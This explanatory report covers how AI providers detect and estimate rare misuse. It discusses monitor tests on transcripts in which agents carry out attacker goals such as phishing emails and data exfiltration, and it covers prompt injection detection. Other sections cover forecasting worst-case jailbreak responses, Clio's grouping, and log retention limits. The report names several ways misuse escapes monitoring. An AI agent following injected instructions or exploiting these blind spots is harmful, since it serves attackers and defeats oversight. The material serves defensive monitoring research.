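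Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent agrees at message 25 to send an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A first flag between those two messages earns credit, but a first flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

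Pramod and colleagues tested 17 configurations of monitors, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. These are the results for four of them on the projects split into pieces, with the same language model, Gemma 4, doing the monitoring:

| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
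| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Passages picked out from the conversation as evidence | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest score in the first column has the lowest in the second. Prompt injection was easier to detect for monitors that judged the agent's actions. The monitor in the third row flagged 99.7% of those attacks, 95% of them inside the window. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation barely distinguished the attacks from harmless transcripts.

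Nearly all the flags that missed the window came too early, often during preparations that did no harm by themselves. When Pramod and colleagues allowed the first flag to come up to four messages before the window, the share with credit rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the service does with it. An early flag that automatically stops the agent may interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but one that only brings the account to an investigator's attention may be the most useful kind.

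Early flags also make daily totals harder to interpret. In a further test by Pramod and colleagues, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested. Such a total would include both harm that happened and harm the agent had refused to do. Both may deserve attention, but a rise in the total could come from either.

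The results probably overstate somewhat how well the monitors perform. A single language model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, and the monitors did not face attackers who adapted to them. Pramod and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for the split-up projects.

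The allowed rate of false flags is also high for a large service. If the example's 10 million exchanges formed a million conversations, flagging 10% of the harmless ones would produce about 100,000 false flags a day, more than 40 times as many as the noisy classifier produces. That would be about 4,200 an hour, so a burst that added 40 flags would be only 0.6 standard deviations above the hourly average.

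## Estimating rare risks from stored data

An alarm responds to misuse that has already begun, but a company also has to estimate how likely events worse than any in its log are, for instance when it decides whether a new model is ready for release. Wind engineers have a similar problem, because a turbine should withstand storms stronger than any recorded at its site.

Analysts can apply extreme value theory to either daily aggregates or raw event logs. This branch of statistics extrapolates from only the largest observations. A curve fitted to all the data mostly reflects ordinary values, and two curves that agree closely on those values can differ greatly in the far tail.

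### Maxima and exceedances

The theory has two standard inputs. One is the maximum of each bin, such as the strongest wind in each year. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maximum of many independent values settles into a stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern must belong to a single family:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, s the spread and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with no upper limit, and a negative ξ means there is an upper limit. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/s)).

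The other input is every value above a high threshold. The chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than y is roughly (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ), with the same ξ but usually a different s. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. When ξ is zero it becomes e^(−y/s), so if a tenth of these values exceed the threshold by more than one unit, a hundredth exceed it by more than two. This input uses more of the data, since a year with three great storms contributes three values instead of one.

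Extreme value theory can use either the maximum from each period or the values above a high threshold, and daily averages supply neither. If an engineer applied the theory to daily mean wind speeds, the result would be the highest daily mean to expect in 50 years, not the strongest gale. Similarly, the highest daily mean severity score doesn't show how severe the worst exchange was. A count of values above the threshold is half of what the threshold method needs, because it doesn't show how far above the threshold they were. A stored daily maximum can be used directly.

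Another problem is that severity scores cannot exceed 1. If a classifier gives 0.99 to a request for help with a crude explosive, it can give only a slightly higher score to something a thousand times as harmful. Extrapolating such scores can estimate how often the classifier will be nearly certain of harm, but not how bad the harm could get.

### How clustering reduces the evidence

Both inputs are harder to interpret when extremes come in clusters. A storm can push a dozen successive readings over the threshold, but it is still only one storm. The extremal index, θ, measures this. If F(x) is the share of all values at or below x, then for high x

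P(maximum of n values ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θn)

The maximum of the n values therefore behaves like the maximum of only θn independent values. The index θ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster.

To estimate θ, an engineer first groups neighbouring exceedances. For example, the wind might pass 20 m/s at 02:10, 02:20, 02:40, 11:30, 22:00 and 22:10 on one day. If exceedances less than six hours apart count as the same storm, there are three storms and θ is about 3/6, or 0.5. The engineer then keeps only the highest reading from each storm.

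The six-hour rule would work badly on the example log because the 24 ordinary high scores, which come from unrelated people, arrive about once an hour, and the rule would merge nearly the whole day into one cluster. Grouping by account works better. The day of the burst has 64 high scores. The 40 from one account form a single cluster and the other 24 form one each, which gives 25 clusters and a θ of 25/64, or about 0.39.

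Clustering also makes a quiet period weaker evidence that the risk is low. If extreme exchanges average four a year and occur independently, only about 2% of years pass without one. If they come in independent batches of four, averaging one batch a year, about 37% of years pass without any.

### How engineers estimate the 50-year wind

The international standard for turbine design, IEC 61400-1, includes the 50-year wind at hub height among its design parameters, as *Reviewing methods and assumptions for high-resolution large-scale onshore wind energy potential assessments* (2021) explains. The 50-year wind is the speed that the highest ten-minute average in any given year has a 2% chance of exceeding. The name can mislead, because a turbine that stands for 20 years has a 33% chance of experiencing a wind above that speed.

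With a Gumbel distribution, the 50-year wind is μ + 3.9s. If the annual maxima at a site average 25 m/s and have a standard deviation of 3 m/s, μ is about 23.7 and s about 2.3, which gives a 50-year wind of 32.8 m/s.

The best basis for estimating extreme winds at a site is more than ten years of good measurements there, according to Larsén and Ott (2022) in *Adjusted spectral correction method for calculating extreme winds in tropical-cyclone-affected water areas*. Such records hardly exist for the seas that tropical cyclones cross, so engineers often use computer reconstructions of past weather instead. The grid points in these reconstructions are tens of kilometres apart, which smooths the wind much as averaging over time does and makes the annual maxima too low.

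Larsén and other colleagues had already developed a remedy, the spectral correction, in *Recipes for Correcting the Impact of Effective Mesoscale Resolution*. It relies on a formula for the wind speed that a site reaches about once a year, assuming that the wind varies as a Gaussian process, in which values follow a bell curve:

once-a-year wind = mean + √m₀ × √(2 ln(T√(m₂/m₀)))

T is one year and m₀ is the variance. m₂ is the variance at each frequency times the square of that frequency, summed over all frequencies, so fast changes count heavily. √(m₂/m₀) is the rate at which the wind rises past its mean. At a site with a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 4 m/s, the formula gives 21.1 m/s if the wind rises past its mean 0.6 times a day, and 23.7 m/s if it does so six times. A smoothed record can therefore have nearly the right variance and still give extremes that are too low.

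The correction restores the fast changes by using the known shape of the wind's power spectrum. Between time scales of about a day and ten minutes, the spectrum of real wind falls roughly in proportion to f^(−5/3), where f is the frequency. Larsén and Ott set the height of this curve from the smoothed data at about one cycle a day, where those data are still reliable. They then replace the smoothed spectrum with the curve at all higher frequencies up to 72 cycles a day, the limit for ten-minute data. They calculate the once-a-year wind with and without the replacement, multiply every annual maximum by the ratio of the first to the second, and fit a Gumbel distribution to the results.

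Hansen, Larsén and colleagues (2016) tested the correction at six sites in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States in *Extreme Wind Calculation Applying Spectral Correction Method*. Larsén and Ott consider it reasonable for storms at such latitudes. The correction can even start from six-hourly data. *The impact of Climate Change on extreme winds over northern Europe*, by Larsén, Imberger and Hannesdóttir, used such data from 18 climate models.

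In tropical cyclones, however, the corrected values were still far too low. A detailed simulation of Typhoon Megi, which passed Taiwan in 2016, had three to five times as much variability as data from a coarser model. Larsén and Ott had to raise the curve by up to a factor of 15 until the 50-year wind at one point in the Pacific matched an independent estimate of about 73 m/s. Their results agree well with that estimate across the region, but they calibrated the method with it, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

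So the correction requires knowing how much variation the smoothing removed, on which time scales, and how that variation relates to the extremes. For wind, this knowledge comes from physics and from measurements at many other sites. There is no equivalent for AI logs. Basit and colleagues measured how request volume varies across time scales, but nobody has published the same measurement for severity scores, and there is no reason to expect one law to hold for every service. The bell curve assumption would also fail, because most scores are close to zero and a few are very high.

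A company could still build a rough correction of its own. While it has raw entries for the past 30 days, it can compare each day's aggregates with that day's worst exchanges, then apply the relation to older days for which it has only the aggregates. This assumes that misuse clustered the same way on those older days. As the typhoons suggest, a relation learned from ordinary weeks would probably underestimate the worst exchanges in a week with an organised attack.

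### Forecasting a model's worst response

In related work, AI researchers have used extreme value theory to estimate how close the most dangerous of a very large number of prompts will come to getting a harmful answer. A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to use the smaller set to forecast the worst result in the larger one in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

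Jones and colleagues' method depends on variation in a model's answers. The same prompt may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A test that records one answer per prompt would probably show only refusals, whereas p shows how close each prompt came to getting a harmful answer.

They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then in the tail

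log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line, fit to the ten highest scores in the test and extended to the point where S is 1/n. One prompt in n should exceed the score at that point.

In a test of 1,000 prompts, say one prompt in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a third. If the straight line continues, −log p shrinks by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a p above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a p above 1.7%.

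For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then calculated, without generating any answers, the probability that each of four Claude models would respond to a prompt with one particular harmful sentence. They used the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

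For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude, so that 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
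| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row matters because small probabilities add up across many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

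The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually roughly right but occasionally useless, and a company with a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of the useless ones.

The forecasts were better in a smaller and more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues generated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term from the harmful instructions, rather than calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. Forecasts of the highest p for up to 10,000 prompts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. When p exceeded 50% only in the larger set of prompts, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

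### Tests on other models and on real prompts

Using a fixed sentence was a weakness, because a model can give the same harmful instructions in many other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered one. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original model.

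Angell and colleagues' tests of five openly available models on 313 harmful requests show why such estimates are needed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on a single try, but 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. They also found that they could use extreme value theory to accurately predict average and worst-case risk for requests outside the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate rare outputs, which could also supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues extrapolate.

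Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test with prompts that real people had written. They took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and calculated the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They applied Jones and colleagues' method to eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using 44 prompts to make each forecast for a larger set. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least some set sizes. At the worst set size for each model, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend with model size.

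The test's small size, 44 prompts, may explain some of this. Schwarzer and Niekum also ran larger tests with a similar score on one model, always forecasting for a set ten times as large. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Forecasts of several other quantities, including the length of answers, were mostly too high. A company therefore couldn't correct the method's forecasts by subtracting a constant bias.

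Schwarzer and Niekum show that a forecast can be far too low when the test misses a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 300 uses an unusually effective attack, a test of 44 prompts has an 86% chance of including none, while a set of 900 has a 95% chance of including at least one. When the test includes none, the line describes only the common prompts. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead would not help, because the test contains no information about the missing kind. This is a serious problem for severe misuse, since the cases that companies report often involve a few people doing something that hardly anyone else does.

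One proposal is to train the model until its worst cases follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the first attempt produced models that replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by working towards the tail in stages. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, answers that pass three stages have a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. But the prompts are artificial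 strings of word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They drew the test prompts and the larger set from the same fixed pool of model-written prompts, and never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Real users adapt their prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so someone who keeps rewording a refused request is searching for the wordings most likely to produce a harmful answer, not drawing prompts at random.

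Prompts from a real log would include some of those rewordings, but the service could rerun them only if it had kept their text. The severity score of the one answer a user happened to get is no substitute. Old prompts also go out of date. Williams and colleagues point out that new tools, applications and world events change what people ask, and that old prompts may not trigger failures that come from a model's new abilities.

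### When the record contains no events

Even if a company has no severe events on record to extrapolate from, it can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on their rate, as in the random sample of 600 Ash conversations. If each of n independent exchanges has a probability p of being severe, the chance of seeing no severe exchange is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, which is the upper limit.

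If the example service screened every exchange for 100 days and found no severe ones, n would be a billion and the limit would be three per billion, or about 11 severe exchanges a year.

Clustering makes that limit far too low. If severe exchanges come in bursts of 40, the independent events are the bursts, and 100 days without one rule out only rates above about 11 bursts a year, or 440 exchanges. The limit on exchanges becomes 3/(θn), with θ equal to 1/40. A record with no events has no bursts from which to estimate θ, so the company would have to take it from another source, such as the published cases.

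The simple limit holds when a company randomly samples exchanges from one finished day to estimate what share of that day's exchanges were severe, because random selection breaks up the bursts. It fails when the company samples whole accounts or uses past days to judge future ones.

Imperfect detection also raises the limit: a classifier that misses half of all severe exchanges doubles it. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. With that many replies, 3/n would be 0.0004%, but their detection threshold was about 0.003% because they made two further assumptions. They allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once, which raises the 3 to 5.3. They also assumed that their audit would be certain to notice a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, which raises the 5.3 to 20.

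For the most serious harms, even a limit of 11 bursts a year offers little reassurance. To show by this method alone that such bursts happen less than once a decade, a service would need 30 years of complete records with no bursts, and its users and models could not change during that time.

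## What privacy rules and retention limits remove

Complete records are hard to get, partly because companies deliberately remove entries. They leave small groups out of their reports so that nobody can recognise the people in them, and they delete the text of conversations after a set time. Either step can make a rare event disappear, even though neither involves averaging over time.

The best-documented example of leaving out small groups is Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its design and testing in *Clio*. Anthropic still uses it, now mostly under the name Anthropic Insights.

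### How Clio groups conversations

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A language model reads each one and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Each answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other identifying details. Ordinary software computes simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.

Clio then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups by placing each one in the group whose average is nearest. The analysts choose k in advance, and it can be many thousands.

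Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts. For each group that remains, a model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and a description. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that could still identify someone. Analysts can browse the remaining groups in a hierarchy that runs from broad categories, such as writing, to narrow ones.

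Anthropic has not published the minimum numbers, in 2024 or since. Tamkin and colleagues also keep k secret, because anyone who knew it could estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Anthropic does publish minimums for places in its data on economic use. They are 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state, according to a copy of the notes on Baselight, a dataset-hosting site.

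The 2024 tests of Clio found few errors. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their group. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic. On a second set about harmful subjects, it matched 84%. But the topics in these tests averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so the results do not show how Clio handles a topic with only one conversation.

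In the privacy tests of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a specific organisation. About 1.5% of the summaries did, and the tests found no such information in the group descriptions.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the system as of August 2026, by which time the company had used it to give three outside research teams data on Claude. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations. Staff removed or edited a further 2–3% of the open-ended groups before sharing them. Where those groups described misuse, staff cut only the parts about how users had got around Claude's safeguards. This is sensible, but it means outsiders learn less about the users who got around them.

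Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published groups. In two weeks they identified no users, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will hide more small groups.

### How a lone user disappears

Suppose that the user behind the example burst opens a new conversation for each of the 40 requests, all of them about breaking into a hospital's network. The service runs Clio on all of the day's conversations, about a million, with invented minimums of 25 conversations and ten accounts:

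| Group | Conversations | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix errors in a website | 8,200 | 6,900 | Kept |
| Plan a hospital's network | 340 | 290 | Kept |
| Break into a hospital's network | 40 | 1 | Discarded |

The third group has enough conversations but too few accounts, so an analyst never sees it. Clio would have kept the group if the same 40 requests had come from 40 accounts. Counting flags by account easily catches the lone user but misses requests spread across 40 accounts, so a service has good reason to use both methods.

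Sampling can remove the group even when the requests come from 40 accounts. A sample of 250,000 from the day's million conversations would contain about ten of the 40, below the minimum of 25. Processing every conversation may be affordable. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 short conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, the example day would cost about $490.

A smaller number of severe conversations might never form a group of their own. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, and Anthropic merges some groups that fall below its minimums. Suppose four conversations about break-ins end up in a group with 600 about ordinary network security. They still count towards the total of 604, but there is a 71% chance that none of their summaries is among the 50 the model reads before naming the group. Even if the model reads one, it has instructions to choose a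 name that reflects most of the group.

But the instructions also slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic warns that a group's name can therefore sound more severe than a typical conversation in it. One of the four conversations might affect the description of the whole group, but an analyst could not tell from the description whether it referred to four conversations or 400.

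Suppressing a small category does not always hide its count. In Anthropic's own example, a report on a group of 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium, and omits the high category because it is too small. Readers can subtract to find that the high category contains one conversation. The same subtraction would reveal a single conversation in a suppressed "severe" category, though not what it was about or who wrote it.

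The published data also has low time resolution. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that it now samples conversations continuously and can see hourly patterns, such as a peak in requests for sleep advice around 5 a.m., but the data it released with the report is monthly. The samples for the three research groups also left out business and API customers, so an attacker using a company's stolen API key would not appear in them.

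Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Misuse that only grouping reveals

Grouping can also expose misuse that someone reading one conversation at a time would miss. In late September 2024, Clio grouped a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), no individual conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts revealed an automated spam network, which Anthropic removed.

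A severity score would probably not have helped, because a request for keywords is harmless and should get a low score. Someone who read every conversation might still have missed the network without comparing the accounts. Clio similarly found an operation that used the same elaborate prompt from many accounts to produce sexual role-play, and another that resold access to Claude. The wording in several of these attempts varied enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio groups conversations by meaning.

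The spam network and the hospital break-in call for different kinds of summary. Grouping conversations by similarity works well for finding the network, which consisted of many harmless-looking conversations that resembled one another. The break-in involves only a few harmful conversations, and they resemble little else.

Grouping also helped Anthropic find errors in its classifiers. A model gave each conversation a "concern" score from 1 to 5. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs.

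However, this comparison uses averages, which can hide rare, severe cases. In a group of 100 conversations, one with a score of 5 and 99 with a score of 1 average 1.04. The published chart leaves out groups that average below 1.75, so this group would appear only if at least 19 conversations scored 5 and the rest scored 1. The chart is good at showing the kinds of content a classifier regularly misses, but it would not reveal that a classifier had missed a single catastrophic request.

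### When safety staff can trace a group to accounts

Anthropic runs a separate version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts. In research runs, employees have no access to the original conversations.

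The process starts with a group of conversations whose description suggests a violation, such as "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails". Designated safety staff can then read the conversations, look into the accounts and ban them if necessary. In 2024 Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically just for appearing in a group, since a group can include innocent users.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations related to American politics and then ran Clio on those. This is another case of classifying before summarising, which makes small groups easier to find because the millions of conversations about other things have already been filtered out. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit.

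In the example, the safety version would keep the group of 40 conversations from one account. It would still have trouble isolating a single severe conversation, because k-means can place that conversation in a larger group even without the minimum. Anthropic also excludes from the safety version certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which it does not store their conversations.

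### How long providers keep conversations

Deletion can remove an event that every earlier step preserved. Retention limits of about a month, such as the 30 days at AWS, are common for ordinary traffic.

Model developers' terms differ more and change often. In 2025 OpenAI generally kept API traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days. Anthropic kept consumers' conversations for up to five years if the consumers let it train models on them. Otherwise, it generally kept them for 30 days after deletion. If its classifiers flagged a conversation as a violation, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

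Under terms like Anthropic's, an investigator who asks later can learn less. Suppose the user behind the burst has opted out of training and deletes the conversations the same day. If the police ask about them two months later, the service has only the text that a classifier flagged. After three years, it has only the scores. They would show that a classifier once rated some exchanges as dangerous, but nobody could check whether it was right or run a better classifier on the text.

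Someone planning serious misuse would presumably opt out of training, so the five-year record mostly covers people with little to hide. If someone works on a weapon for three months without triggering a classifier and deletes each conversation as soon as it ends, a 30-day limit leaves only the last third of the work in the record, without the early questions that might reveal its purpose.

Customers with zero-retention agreements leave the least data. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but if it misses one, there is no text to search later. Providers usually give these agreements to organisations they have vetted, and a hospital or law firm has good reasons to want one. But vetting an organisation does not protect it from an attacker who steals its credentials. Zero retention differs from Microsoft's exemption from human review, which limits who may read flagged material.

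### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify situations in which the system poses a risk and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems in their work. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

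A system that stored only daily totals would probably not meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires records of events. But the Act does not generally require anyone to keep the full text of an exchange. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

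High-risk systems are mainly those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and migration, and those in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it, so these articles would not require the example service to keep the 40 exchanges for six months, or at all.

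The duty also does not pass automatically to the company that made the underlying model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine tools that rank job applicants using another company's model. The tool's provider must meet the requirements, although it may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. If the model's host deletes its copy of the traffic after 30 days, the tool's provider needs its own log. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company based outside the EU is not exempt if it sells the tool there.

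None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore still lack a finished official standard for what a log should contain.

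A system already on the market before the relevant date generally does not have to comply with these duties until its design changes significantly, so a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could run for years without the required logs. For some products, the European Commission can also limit the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 where other safety laws give equivalent protection.

One of the 2026 amendments does apply to general-purpose services. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. The European Union lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards but sets no period for keeping logs.

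### The privacy case against raw logs

The main argument against keeping raw logs is that nearly all the people in them have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of conversations contain identifying information, as in the 2024 test, the example service adds about 100,000 such conversations every day. A 30-day log would hold three million of them, and a six-month log about 18 million. A thief who copied the log would get them all, so the harm from a breach grows with the retention period.

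Going by Anthropic's list of privacy harms, such a thief might discover that a named person had asked about bankruptcy, or infer that they had a serious illness. A leak could also expose a small religious congregation or a company's unannounced product. The test at Imperial College London doesn't show that raw logs are safe, because the testers worked only with published group descriptions.

Besides theft, employees could misuse their access to raw logs, and Tamkin and colleagues report that civil society groups raised the question of government access to such data. Strict access controls reduce misuse by employees but do little about a court order. People, including those who most need help, may also stop asking about their health or their marriage if they expect a company to keep their words for years.

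EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. The AI Act leaves that law in force. A company that wanted to keep every conversation for years would have to justify it, and the possibility that one might prove important is a weak justification for keeping the conversations of millions of ordinary users.

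Companies have reason to keep text because they discover some misuse late, and because deleting it can be unfair to users who were wrongly flagged. Suppose a job seeker's CV triggers a classifier by mistake and a violation score goes on record. While the text exists, a reviewer can see the mistake in seconds. If the company deletes the text and keeps the score for years, it protects the user's privacy in one way, but neither the user nor a reviewer can show that the flag was false.

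Keeping flagged text longer than the rest, as Anthropic did in 2025, is a reasonable compromise. It exposes far fewer people than keeping the full log for as long, and the flagged conversations are the ones investigators are most likely to need. But a severe exchange that the classifier misses is still deleted on the shorter schedule.

How much a 30-day retention limit matters depends on how often companies learn of severe misuse that no classifier flagged, and how long after the event they learn of it. Keeping everything for a year would add a great deal of risk for little benefit if most such discoveries come within a month, but if many come later, the 30-day limit is destroying evidence that investigators need. Companies could help settle this by publishing how many of their investigations needed text they had already deleted, but none appears to have done so.

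## Summaries that keep rare events

Some summaries can still reveal a burst long after a service has deleted its raw entries. Most take up a few kilobytes an hour, so storage is rarely an obstacle. The table compares seven summaries for the hour of the example burst. With the original classifier, about one ordinary exchange an hour scores above 0.9, and the burst adds 40 exchanges that score 0.95.

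| Hourly summary | What the service stores | Does the burst show? | How to get the daily figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Sum of scores and number of exchanges | Barely | Add the sums, add the numbers, then divide |
| Exceedance counts | Number of scores above each threshold | Yes, 41 instead of 1 | Add |
| Maximum | Highest score | No | Take the highest |
| 99.9th percentile | One score | No | Impossible |
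| Histogram | Number of scores in each range | Yes, if the top range is narrow | Add, range by range |
| Quantile sketch | Compact data for estimating any percentile | Depends on the design | Merge |
| Flags per account | Account identifiers and counts | Yes, 40 from one account | Add, account by account |

The last column matters because a service may later want daily or monthly figures when it has only the hourly ones left.

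### Counts and maxima

A service could count how many scores pass 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 in each hour. During the burst, the count above 0.9 jumps while the count above 0.99 stays the same, so an analyst can tell roughly how severe the extra exchanges were. The analyst can't later recover the count for a threshold the service didn't record, such as 0.93. Hourly counts of exchanges add up to a correct daily count, but hourly counts of accounts do not, because an account with flags in five different hours would be counted five times.

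The daily maximum is the highest of the 24 hourly maxima. But a maximum doesn't show whether one exchange scored high or 40 did. If the ordinary high scores are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, about 39% of normal hours contain a score of 0.95 or more, and practically every day does.

The maximum number of flags that any one account received in the hour works much better. It is usually 1 and would be 40 during the burst. It doesn't identify anyone, so a service could keep it indefinitely. The service has to compute the highest daily total for an account separately, because it can differ from the highest hourly value.

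Some commercial tools already store maxima. According to Sysdig's *Data Aggregation*, the company's monitoring system keeps the maximum, minimum, sum and count when it merges older data into longer bins, so users can look for brief spikes that an average would hide. But by default the system averages across the members of a group, such as servers. If one of ten servers peaked at 100% of capacity and the others at 10%, a chart that took the maximum over time and the average over servers would show 19%.

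### How much a stored maximum can add

Research on wind erosion gives a measured example. Soil blows away only when the wind is strong enough, typically above about 5 m/s near the ground, so erosion models need hourly speeds. Some weather stations have only daily figures. Guo (2013), in *A simple method to downscale daily wind statistics to hourly wind data*, rebuilds the hours from the daily mean and maximum:

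speed at hour n = mean + (maximum/π) × cos(nπ/12)

If only the mean is available, half the mean replaces maximum/π. Guo sets any negative speeds to zero. On a day with a mean of 4.5 m/s and a maximum of 9 m/s, the mean alone suggests no erosion, but the rebuilt speeds reach 7.4 m/s.

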